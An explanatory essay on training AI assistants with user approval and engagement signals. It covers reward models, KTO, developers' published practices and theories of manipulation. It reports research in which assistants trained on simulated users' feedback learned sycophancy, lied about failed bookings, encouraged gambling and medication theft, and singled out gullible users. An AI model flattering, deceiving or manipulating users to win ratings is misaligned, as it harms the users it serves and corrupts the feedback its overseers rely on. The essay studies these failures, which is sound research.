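# User approval and engagement as training signals: can theories of manipulation show which feedback to discount?

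## What are approval and engagement signals, and how does training use them?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's reactions to its answers. An *approval signal* is a person's explicit judgement of an output, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. An *engagement signal* is behaviour that a developer takes as a sign of value, such as a long session, another message or a return visit the next day. *Preference training* adjusts the model to produce outputs that people rate more highly or choose more often.

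All this assumes that people tend to like what helps them. Mostly they do. But people also like praise and agreement, and a model that supplies these when the case calls for correction shows *sycophancy*. *Benefit*, in what follows, means what in fact serves the user, as distinct from what the user likes at the moment of rating. (Who gets to say what serves the user is itself in dispute.)

### Where the feedback comes from

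Traditionally, the signal comes from paid annotators, who read a conversation and choose between two candidate replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators judged the last reply in a stored conversation, and others chatted with a character live and judged each turn. Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, so annotators' choices can also be a measure of engagement. Annotators often disagree. A model trained on these comparisons matched one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time on the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

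Users also give feedback, though rarely. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart, the "love" reaction. They still wanted this feedback because annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and users may care about other things.

Engagement signals don't require users to deliberately judge anything. Nie and colleagues recorded whether a user sent another message within ten minutes. To compare whole models, they used two broader measures: breadth, which is roughly how regularly people use the product, and depth, which is how much those people use it. Engagement and approval are hard to separate in practice. Han and colleagues chose one approval signal, the heart, over another, the thumbs-up, partly because it better predicted which users would stay. When the share of hearts on a user's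 first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of the user being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

AI systems can also give feedback in place of people. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user in a conversation and gives the rating a real user might give. An AI judge assesses an output against a standard the developer wrote. Meta's judges, for example, looked for preachy replies and needless refusals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often add synthetic data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but that human feedback still plays a central role. They also say that most preference datasets capture only short-term preferences.

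### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can rate every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which predicts from human judgements how highly people would rate an output. The usual recipe is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and ties the scores to choices. For answers A and B to the same prompt:

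P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead gives nearly 100%.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to open a bakery. Answer A praises the plan, while answer B points out that it leaves out the rent. A hundred annotators compare the two, and 75 choose A. The best fit gives A a score ln(75/25), or about 1.10, higher than B's, since σ(1.10) ≈ 0.75. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3.10 and 2.00 fit as well as 1.10 and 0.

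Training reaches such a gap in small steps. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss that the reward model is trained to minimise as −ln σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one), averaged over all comparisons. At a gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 for each vote for A and 1.39 for each vote for B, so a surprising vote pulls harder on the scores than an expected one. With 75 votes for A and 25 for B, the pulls balance. The reward model is usually a language model itself, fitted to many thousands of comparisons, so it generalises. If praise wins often enough, the reward model will give praise high scores in conversations that no annotator saw.

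The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Maximising the score alone can ruin other qualities, such as grammar, so a penalty limits how far the assistant can change from its starting point. A milder method, rejection sampling, generates several answers, keeps the one with the highest score and adds it to the assistant's training examples.

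The gap is 1.10 whatever the 75 annotators' reasons for choosing A, whether they thought the praise was deserved or were swayed by flattery.

### Training on single thumbs

A user who presses thumbs-up has normally seen only one answer, so there is no pair of answers to apply the formula to. Developers can instead train a model to predict the reaction. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, after raising the share that had received a heart to a tenth. The model's score is the probability that a user will give a reply a heart.

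Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each rated answer, KTO asks how much more likely the model in training is to give that answer than the starting model was. The logarithm of that ratio, *r*, serves as the answer's score. The reference point, *z*, is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Training then tries to increase these values:

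- for an approved answer, λ₁ · σ(β(r − z))
- for a disapproved answer, λ₂ · σ(β(z − r))

Here β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λ's let a developer weight approvals and disapprovals differently. Approved answers have to become more likely relative to the model's overall drift, so a change that shifts all answers together gains nothing. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat a leading method that needs pairs of answers.

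Because σ flattens out at both ends, an example whose score lies far from the reference point has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may help, since a thumbs-up on an answer that the model has otherwise learned to avoid may well be a mistake. It may also be a hard but important example, which KTO would then fail to learn from. The flattening protects against unusual ratings, so it doesn't protect against flattery that many users reward.

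### What developers are known to do with user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four attractions of user feedback as a training signal: it costs the developer nothing, it can support continuous training, it lets an assistant adapt to each person, and satisfied users are good for business.

Meta has published the most detail. In a live test on the Meta AI chatbot, Han and colleagues trained directly on predicted heart reactions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Nie and colleagues stated that their goal was engagement, and seven of the eight models that Meta released after the product's launch raised it, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But Nie and colleagues decided not to train directly on predicted user reactions. Users tended to press thumbs-up when saying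 thanks or goodnight at the end of a conversation, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. They also tended to skip the button when the assistant asked a clarifying question, so the predictor learned to score wordy answers above questions. Nie and colleagues kept two predictors, one for thumbs-up and one for continuing the chat, but used them only to help rank candidate answers in rejection sampling. The main reward came from the annotators.

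OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result, and that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a notice from the same week that describes these ratings as one of the ways OpenAI teaches its models to apply its principles, so their use was not limited to that update. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that the company had "changed how we use feedback", but did not describe the change. The same post plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is still an engagement signal,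 though arguably a better one.

Later documents describe aims more than methods. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and the company says it is not a full account of training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises that description around five values.

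The public record mainly shows that Anthropic may train on user feedback. When a consumer presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it to train models, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic has a similar provision for business customers. Neither the page nor the provision shows how much of this feedback Anthropic uses in training, or in what form.

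User ratings have shaped widely used assistants, but as of late 2026 outsiders don't know how much weight OpenAI or Anthropic now gives a thumbs-up, or whether either company treats some thumbs-ups as less trustworthy than others.

### Four ways to discount a rating

*Discounting* means giving a rating less weight in training. We can suppose, unrealistically, that the developer in the bakery example knows that 30 of the 75 votes for praise came from annotators misled by the praise.

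The developer can delete those votes, which leaves 45 against 25. The gap falls from 1.10 to 0.59, but praise still wins. Nie and colleagues at Meta used deletion for other faults, filtering out pairs according to differences in length or number of emojis so that the reward model would not learn to prefer such surface features. Deletion doesn't always work. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even proper ones, and when Han and colleagues tried to remove the data that led to a bias against refusals, the bias barely changed.

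Down-weighting keeps the votes but counts them for less. At half weight, the score is 60 against 25 and the gap is 0.88. A developer who can't pick out individual votes can reduce the weight of the whole signal. Han and colleagues compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart reward. Compared with a weight of 0, a weight of 0.1 brought 9.7% more hearts and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%, while a weight of 0.3 brought 28% more hearts and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. At 0.3, the assistant also began saying goodbye unnecessarily, because farewells attract hearts. A lower weight limited the damage but also reduced the influence of every sincere heart.

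Relabelling reverses the suspect votes. The count becomes 45 against 55, the gap becomes −0.20, and the answer about the rent wins. This is by far the strongest remedy, and it needs the strongest evidence, because the developer has to believe that the other answer was better, not just that the vote is unreliable, which would be enough to delete it.

The last option is to leave the ratings unchanged and correct the learned reward, such as by subtracting points for undeserved praise. Any deduction above 1.10 would put the rent first. This works best when someone can say exactly what the error is. Meta's reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, so the team collected extra comparisons to correct it and also changed other training data. The failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Even a well-defined correction can fall short. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis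 from the reward model, but the assistant's average use of them still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply because it was copying the style of earlier turns.

All four remedies presuppose what the example simply granted, that the developer can tell which ratings, or which features of an answer, deserve suspicion.

### Three reasons a high rating can mislead

Suppose the bakery's would-be owner reads the praise and presses thumbs-up. He may not know what rents are like in his town, and would have rated the answer differently if he had seen the figures. Or he may know the plan is weak but, after a miserable week, want cheering up rather than sound advice. More facts about rent would not change his rating then. Or he may have had doubts about the rent until the praise made him confident, in which case the answer partly caused the rating that is supposed to measure it.

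The developer's log shows the same thumbs-up in each case, but the sensible response depends on why the man gave it. If he lacked information, the developer could use better-informed raters or ask again once the consequences are known. If he wanted comfort, the developer has to decide whether comfort was a benefit, which it may have been. If the answer changed his judgement, asking him again straight away will probably produce the same thumbs-up.

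The reasons can also overlap. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant tries to book a ticket and fails, the user can't see the failure, and the assistant learns to report success. The happy user lacks information, but only because the assistant lied. The researchers list four reasons why feedback goes wrong. Users may like validation, be short-sighted, see only part of what the assistant did, or maliciously want to teach it harmful behaviour. All four describe the rater, but the researchers also consider an output's effect on the rater when they use the term *gameable* for users who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback.

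"Harmful means" is hard to define because good answers also change people's minds. If the bakery man had read about the rent, changed his mind and pressed thumbs-up in gratitude, the output would have earned his approval by changing his judgement, but no one would want to discount that rating. Separating the two cases requires an account of which ways of changing a mind are objectionable. Philosophers have tried to provide one in theories of *manipulation*, which is roughly influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable. *Legitimate influence*, by contrast, includes giving good reasons or true information. Can any of these theories identify the ratings that an output won by manipulating the rater, and do so well enough for a developer to act on the result?

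## Why do people reward influence that works on them?

People often don't dislike influence that goes against their interests or rate it poorly, which makes a developer's job harder. Salespeople, teachers and doctors were winning good opinions by pleasing people long before anyone trained a chatbot. Researchers have measured how well this works and, in a few cases, what harm it may do.

### Flattery works even on people who notice it

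Psychologists use the term *ingratiation* for trying to make someone like you, usually for some gain. Methods include complimenting the person and agreeing with their opinions. Even a true compliment can be flattery, because flattery is defined by its purpose. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, found that ingratiation slightly improved how people evaluated someone's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the person. The effects depended on the tactic and on how transparent the attempt seemed.

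In a later meta-analysis, Higgins and colleagues (2003) found that ingratiation correlated with work outcomes, such as interview and performance ratings, at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in real workplaces, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So flattery gives a modest advantage, and ratings depend mostly on other things. But a manager with a detailed form can record separately that an employee is pleasant and that the work is late. A thumbs-up combines liking and judgement in one mark, and Gordon found that ingratiation had a larger effect on liking.

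Flattery can influence people even when they notice it and allow for it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) studied blatant flattery, as when a shop praises the taste of customers it has never met. People corrected for the ulterior motive in their explicit attitude towards the flatterer, which is the opinion they gave after thinking about it. Their implicit attitude, a quicker and less deliberate reaction, stayed more favourable and had more influence on what followed. The researchers told their university, HKUST (2010), that flattery works because people have a basic desire to believe good things about themselves.

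If the same holds for chatbots, warning raters about flattery would improve their considered opinions more than their quick reactions, so a written assessment would be safer feedback than a quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This extrapolates from marketing to conversation, though, and a shop's motives are unusually easy to see.

### Influence as an ordinary skill

Flattery is a small part of how people get their way. David Buss, Gomes and colleagues (1987), in *Tactics of Manipulation*, recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least six months. Each person rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use each of 35 acts to get their partner to do something, and how likely they were to use them to get the partner to stop. They also rated their partner's behaviour. The acts fell into six groups:

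- reason, such as explaining why they wanted it
- charm, such as paying a compliment first
- regression, meaning pouting and sulking
- coercion, such as shouting or threatening
- the silent treatment
- debasement, meaning humbling themselves to get their way

Reason was by far the most common tactic, with an average a little above 5. Charm came second at 2.8, and the other four averaged 2.3 or less. People used more charm when they wanted their partner to start doing something, and more coercion and silence when they wanted the partner to stop. These are reports of how often people use each tactic, and nobody measured which tactics succeeded or whether the partner was better off.

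Partners agreed fairly well about coercion, with a correlation of 0.53 between what one person admitted and what the other reported. For charm, the correlation was 0.36 when the aim was to get the partner to start doing something and only 0.11 when it was to get them to stop. Buss and colleagues suggest that people may fail to notice the tactics that work on them, although habitual charmers may not notice their own charm either. Users can probably report that an assistant nagged them, but reporting that it used charm to win their approval is harder.

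These psychologists used "manipulation" to mean almost any deliberate influence, and they said it need not involve bad intent. In *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992), David Buss extended the list to twelve tactics that people use on partners, friends and parents, and it still included reason. This definition is reasonable in a study of behaviour, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which ratings to discount, because it puts a good argument and a threat in the same category.

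The broad usage came partly from biology. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that animal signals evolve because they change other animals' behaviour in ways that benefit the sender, rather than to share information, which may be true or false. For example, a cuckoo chick's begging gets a reed warbler half its size to feed it.

But receivers evolve too. Warblers that spend a summer raising a cuckoo leave fewer offspring, so natural selection favours warblers that reject suspicious eggs, and then cuckoos whose eggs look more like the warblers' own. Krebs and Dawkins gave more weight to how receivers evolve in a second paper, in 1984. If responding to a signal harmed receivers on average, they would eventually evolve to ignore it.

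"On average" leaves plenty of room for exploitation. Suppose a friendly approach is sincere with probability *p*. Responding warmly gains *b* if the approach is sincere and loses *c* if it isn't. Warmth pays as long as

p · b > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a sincere friend brings a benefit of 1 and a false friend does harm of 5. A person who likes everyone who is nice to them then benefits on average if more than five in six of those people are sincere. If nine in ten are sincere, the expected benefit is 0.9 and the expected harm is 0.5, so the person comes out ahead. If only eight in ten are sincere, the expected benefit falls to 0.8 and the expected harm rises to 1.0, so the person loses on average.

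This explains much of why people reward influence that works on them. Most people who are pleasant, agreeable and persuasive aren't swindlers, and checking each one would take more effort than it was worth. But the habit suits a particular mix of honest and deceptive senders. If the share of deceptive senders grows, people will go on rewarding the same behaviour until they learn otherwise, and evolved resistance takes generations. Even reed warblers, which are fairly good at spotting a foreign egg, will feed the chick once it has hatched.

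### When researchers checked ratings against later outcomes

None of this shows how far approval differs from benefit when people rate something important. To find out, someone has to collect the ratings and later measure what happened to the raters.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used data on more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy to compare how a professor's students rated the teaching, how they did in that course and how they did in later ones. The Academy is close to ideal for this comparison. It assigns students to professors at random, so popular teachers don't attract better students. All sections of a course take the same exams, so a professor can't earn good evaluations by setting an easy one. The follow-on courses are compulsory, so students who learned little can't avoid them.

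Carrell and West found that students' evaluations of their professors predicted achievement in the current course but predicted later achievement poorly. When a professor's students did well as a group in introductory mathematics, they did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more senior and experienced professors in mathematics and science tended to do worse at first and better later. Carrell and West concluded that professors who excel at raising current results teach in ways that improve their evaluations but harm their students' later achievement.

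One possible explanation is that some professors teach to the exam, which students appreciate, while others teach the underlying ideas, which students appreciate only when they need them. Another is that students with a weak first teacher learn to work harder on their own. If so, the low ratings were fair and the later success was a side effect of bad teaching. Random assignment doesn't settle which explanation is right. The Academy is also an unusual university, and the results are averages across professors, so they don't show that any particular student's evaluation was wrong.

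Still, the students rewarded a real benefit, learning the material of the current course, though they couldn't yet see what would help them later. Nothing suggests that the professors manipulated them, so even a good theory of manipulation would give no reason to discount these ratings.

The best-known medical comparison has more alarming findings but provides much weaker evidence. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults from 2000 to 2007, with two years of data on each person and death records for 36,428 of them. Respondents answered questions about their experiences and, as Advisory Board (2012) reported, rated their care from 0 to 10. After adjusting for factors such as chronic illness and self-reported health, the study found that, compared with the least satisfied patients, the most satisfied made fewer emergency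 visits but were more likely to enter hospital, spent about 9% more on drugs and had a 26% higher death rate. Fenton told Cardiology Today (2012) that efforts to satisfy patients may have a downside if they lead to unnecessary care, which carries risks without benefits.

Patients can't be assigned to satisfaction at random, so something else may explain why the most satisfied ones died sooner. Ron Hays, who works on patient surveys, objected that sicker people may need more information and get more of their doctors' time, which could make them more satisfied. If the survey didn't fully capture how ill they were, satisfaction would be linked to earlier death even though illness was the cause. Their high ratings might then be accurate reports of good care. In *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) also gave methodological reasons why the link might be spurious.

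The size of the effect is also suspicious. Brenda Sirovich, in a response to the study, noted that the 26% excess in deaths was far larger than the more immediate effects, such as a 12% excess in hospital admissions. If unnecessary treatment were killing satisfied patients, we would expect the data to show the extra treatment at least as clearly as the extra deaths. Hays added that better care could have prevented only 21% of the 1,287 deaths in the study. For satisfaction to raise total deaths by 26% through those cases alone, the number of such cases would have to more than double. This objection doesn't fully answer Fenton's worry, because an unnecessary operation can kill patients who have some other condition that even good care couldn't have saved them from. Hays also noted that the study used one early rating to predict deaths up to six years later, although patients' experiences of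 care change over time.

The medical study is therefore a reason to check whether patients' satisfaction tracks their health, but it is very weak evidence that pleasing patients causes deaths. The teaching study is much stronger evidence that ratings can reward the wrong thing, though the problem it points to is more students' failure to foresee what will help them later than their response to flattery.

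### Is it a mistake to reward manipulation?

Rewarding influence may be sensible even when it works by charm or misdirection. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that much manipulation and deception is benign and even valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), she gives two arguments against the view that manipulation is wrong because it violates autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. First, a manipulator doesn't take away the other person's choice, and usually relies on that person making one. Second, a rational, autonomous person would not necessarily refuse to be manipulated. Her main example is romantic love, which people cultivate by managing impressions, withholding some feelings and exaggerating others. Few people would want a courtship without any of this. Jeremiah Tillman's *Ethical Seduction* similarly argues that seduction is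 neither good nor bad in itself, and observes that people sometimes want to be swept off their feet.

In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler disagree with Buss about how much autonomy explains. A defender of autonomy can say that someone acting on false information has a choice but is less able to achieve their chosen goals, and so loses autonomy of some kind. The defender can also grant that the manoeuvres of courtship are harmless but deny that they are the kind of manipulation anyone objected to. The second reply doesn't solve a developer's problem, because someone still has to distinguish the harmless kind from the objectionable kind.

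Shlomo Cohen (2025) goes further in a book-length theory that treats manipulation as a broad family of influences without a sharp border. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation as such isn't wrong, because deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy can each make an act wrong but none of them is present in every case of manipulation. He also thinks manipulation is too necessary to a good life to be bad at its core. He calls it a "social lubricant" that eases awkwardness, gets people past psychological barriers and helps them to cooperate where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. One of his cases is calming a nervous guest's insecurities so that the conversation can get going.

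Patricia Greenspan (2003) is more cautious. In one of her examples, someone cheers up a depressed friend by steering the conversation towards the good parts of the friend's life. Announcing the plan would spoil it, but the friend would probably endorse it afterwards, including the method. Greenspan suggests that this later endorsement may justify the manipulation. In her view, objectionable manipulation gives the manipulator an unfair share of power over the other person's choice. One of her doubtful cases is flattering someone who can hand out benefits, which is sometimes acceptable but often depends on neither side saying what they are exchanging.

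A rater is in that position, since a rating benefits whoever is being rated. Yet if Buss and Cohen are even partly right, a developer who deleted every rating won by something other than argument would also delete ratings that express gratitude for tact, encouragement and jokes.

But their arguments concern whether the influence is wrong, and a developer also needs to know whether the rating is informative. A friend who praises a bad haircut does nothing terrible, and the gratitude for the praise is real, but it isn't evidence about the haircut. So a developer might have good reason to discount a rating even if the influence behind it was harmless, at least if the rating is supposed to measure the quality of the advice.

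### What keeps influence in check

Benign manipulation among people mostly stays benign, partly because people can punish harmful manipulation. They deal with each other repeatedly, gossip, bring in friends, and are suspicious. A rating at the end of one conversation preserves some of these checks much better than others.

Of the ordinary protections against manipulation, feedback collection most weakens the one that comes from dealing with the same person repeatedly. Greenspan describes a colleague who always raises serious business just before your class, with an urgency that you catch, to get quick agreement. After several encounters, you remember how the earlier ones turned out and start to treat the urgency as a reason to say no. A user may also catch on by the tenth conversation, but the first nine thumbs-ups are already in the training data, and nobody asks whether the user wants to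 withdraw them. A paid annotator who judges a stored conversation has no later encounter to learn from. Return visits are a better signal in this respect, since a user who discovers that an assistant never booked the ticket may leave for good, but a user who enjoys the assistant's flattery will also return.

Reputation discourages flattery only when people can learn from each other's experience. In a small town, a tailor who flatters customers into buying ugly coats will have trouble finding new customers. A thumbs-up is private, so other users can't learn from it. Reputation does affect whole products, as when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, but it works against faults that many people notice and discuss. It does little to prevent a model from privately praising many users' weak business plans.

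A third party can help because the compliment wasn't meant for them. A friend who comes along to a clothes shop, for example, can say that the coat doesn't fit. A person chatting with an assistant is usually alone, but a developer can ask someone else to read the conversation, as Meta did with some of its annotators. Outsiders have biases of their own. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who watched someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. On reflection the observers might approve of the flatterer, but they also compared themselves with the person praised, which made their spontaneous reaction more negative. A third party may therefore mark down praise that the user deserved. Outsiders also know less about the user's life, which matters when judging whether the advice was good.

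Of these checks, only the listener's own vigilance stays more or less intact in a single conversation. Users can doubt what they read, look things up and press thumbs-down. But vigilance depends on cues, and the most familiar cue is a motive. Customers know that a salesperson wants the sale. An assistant that praises a bakery plan has no visible stake in the bakery, so its praise probably looks more disinterested than a salesperson's, even if training rewarded it for giving praise. In the insincere-flattery experiments, even people who saw the motive corrected their opinion more fully than their liking.

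Another difference is who bears the consequences. Someone who buys a coat because the tailor flattered them has to wear it, which is a good reason to be more careful next time. A user who rewards an assistant's flattery may also suffer for it, but the rating is combined with everyone else's and helps determine what the assistant will tell strangers. The user can't see any harm to those strangers and has little reason to rate more carefully because of it.

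## How does training on approval produce manipulative behaviour?

Nobody has to want a manipulative assistant for training to produce one. If flattering or untruthful answers tend to score well, training makes them more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this process increases agreement with users who are wrong. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.)

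### The condition for a drift towards agreement

Take one prompt, such as the request for an opinion on the bakery plan, from someone who wrongly believes that the plan is sound. The starting model gives each possible answer *y* with some probability π₀(y), and the reward model gives it a score r(y). Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average score without straying too far from the old ones. The best compromise has a known form:

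π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(k · r(y)) / Z

Here *k* is the optimisation pressure, which is high when the penalty for straying from the starting model is weak. Z is the average of e^(k · r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In effect, training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score.

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, so that the average of g is the share of answers that agree. Under the new probabilities, this share equals the old average of g · e^(k · r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share gives

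change in agreement = [average of g · e^(k · r) − (average of g) × (average of e^(k · r))] / Z

The part in square brackets is the covariance between agreeing and e^(k · r) among the answers that the starting model already gives. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers tend to have a higher e^(k · r).

Under weak pressure, e^(k · r) is close to 1 + k · r, and the condition becomes simpler. If the starting model agrees with probability *p*, then

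change in agreement ≈ k · p · (1 − p) · (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of correcting answers)

To a first approximation, then, the gap in mean reward decides the direction.

In the bakery example, praise scored 1.10 higher than the answer about the rent. Suppose the starting model praises the plan 30% of the time, every praising answer scores 1.10 and every answer about the rent scores 0. With k = 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.10, or 2.3 percentage points, and the exact figure is 2.4. With k = 1, praise is weighted by e^1.10, or about 3, so Z is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 and praise rises to 0.9/1.6, or 56% of answers. With k = 2, it rises to 79%.

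The result also depends on how often the model praised weak plans before training. A model that did so 1% of the time would still do so only 3% of the time after one round of training with k = 1. But each round triples the odds of praise, so five rounds would take the same model from 1% to 71%.

The kind of answer that wins most comparisons doesn't always have the higher mean score. Suppose four in five praising answers beat the answer about the rent 75% of the time, but the rest are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Praise then wins 60% of all comparisons, yet its mean score is slightly lower than the rent answer's (0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.04), because winning only 1% of the time lowers an answer's score much more than winning 75% of the time raises it.

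Strong optimisation can also reverse which kind of answer training favours. Suppose every praising answer scores 1, nine in ten answers about the rent score 0, and the tenth explains the problem so well that it scores 5. Praise has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimisation makes praise more common. At k = 1, however, the excellent answers get a factor of about 148, so training strongly favours answers about the rent over praise. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of heavy training from the average rating of each kind of answer.

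### How often do rewards favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

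The researchers then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour. They had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may partly have preferred an encouraging style. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

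On the majority of prompts, optimising the same rewards should make an assistant more willing to correct people, which helps explain some older results that look inconsistent. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's preference comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors of which answer annotators chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so approval can't be the only cause.

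*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the preferred answers in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human feedback seems to reward misplaced agreement in particular cases, so a general taste for flattery would be too simple an explanation.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though they did not test this. Users who press thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, unlike paid annotators reading someone else's conversation.

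### What models learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user approval could produce faults more serious than agreeing with a wrong answer about muscle and fat. Their assistant was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round of training, it talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the assistant on both with KTO, the method described earlier for learning from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then began the next round with the updated assistant.

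They used four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or violence, and rated encouragement highly. The assistant learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to sell the pharmacy's medication was "clever", and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.
- **Bookings.** Besides lying about failed bookings, as described earlier, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking at all, or to go on asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.
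- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online gambling or neglecting their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The assistant already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

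Before training, the assistant almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, so the result wasn't limited to one small model. Early experiments with a different training method gave similar results, though less reliably.

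At first, every simulated user was gameable. That is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. The assistant could see a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the other 98% properly.

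The assistant could learn to target gameable users without seeing the word "gullible". In further tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to target users who liked red. It learned faster than before, perhaps because describing a user as gullible had made the original model more careful. In another test, both groups opened their conversations identically, so the assistant could tell them apart only by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

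The researchers also let a trained assistant write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the assistant almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful aim. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this finding doesn't settle whether the assistant intended to manipulate anyone. The finding still matters for any definition of manipulation that depends on intention, because the behaviour appeared without any instruction to manipulate and usually without a written plan to harm.

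### What simulated users can and can't show

Williams and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated users, so they could decide what each user wanted. The experiments show that if some users reward harmful answers, and the assistant can recognise those users, it can discover the harmful answers through a simple training method and learn when to give them. The experiments can't show how many real people reward such answers, or how often an assistant trained on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would harm someone.

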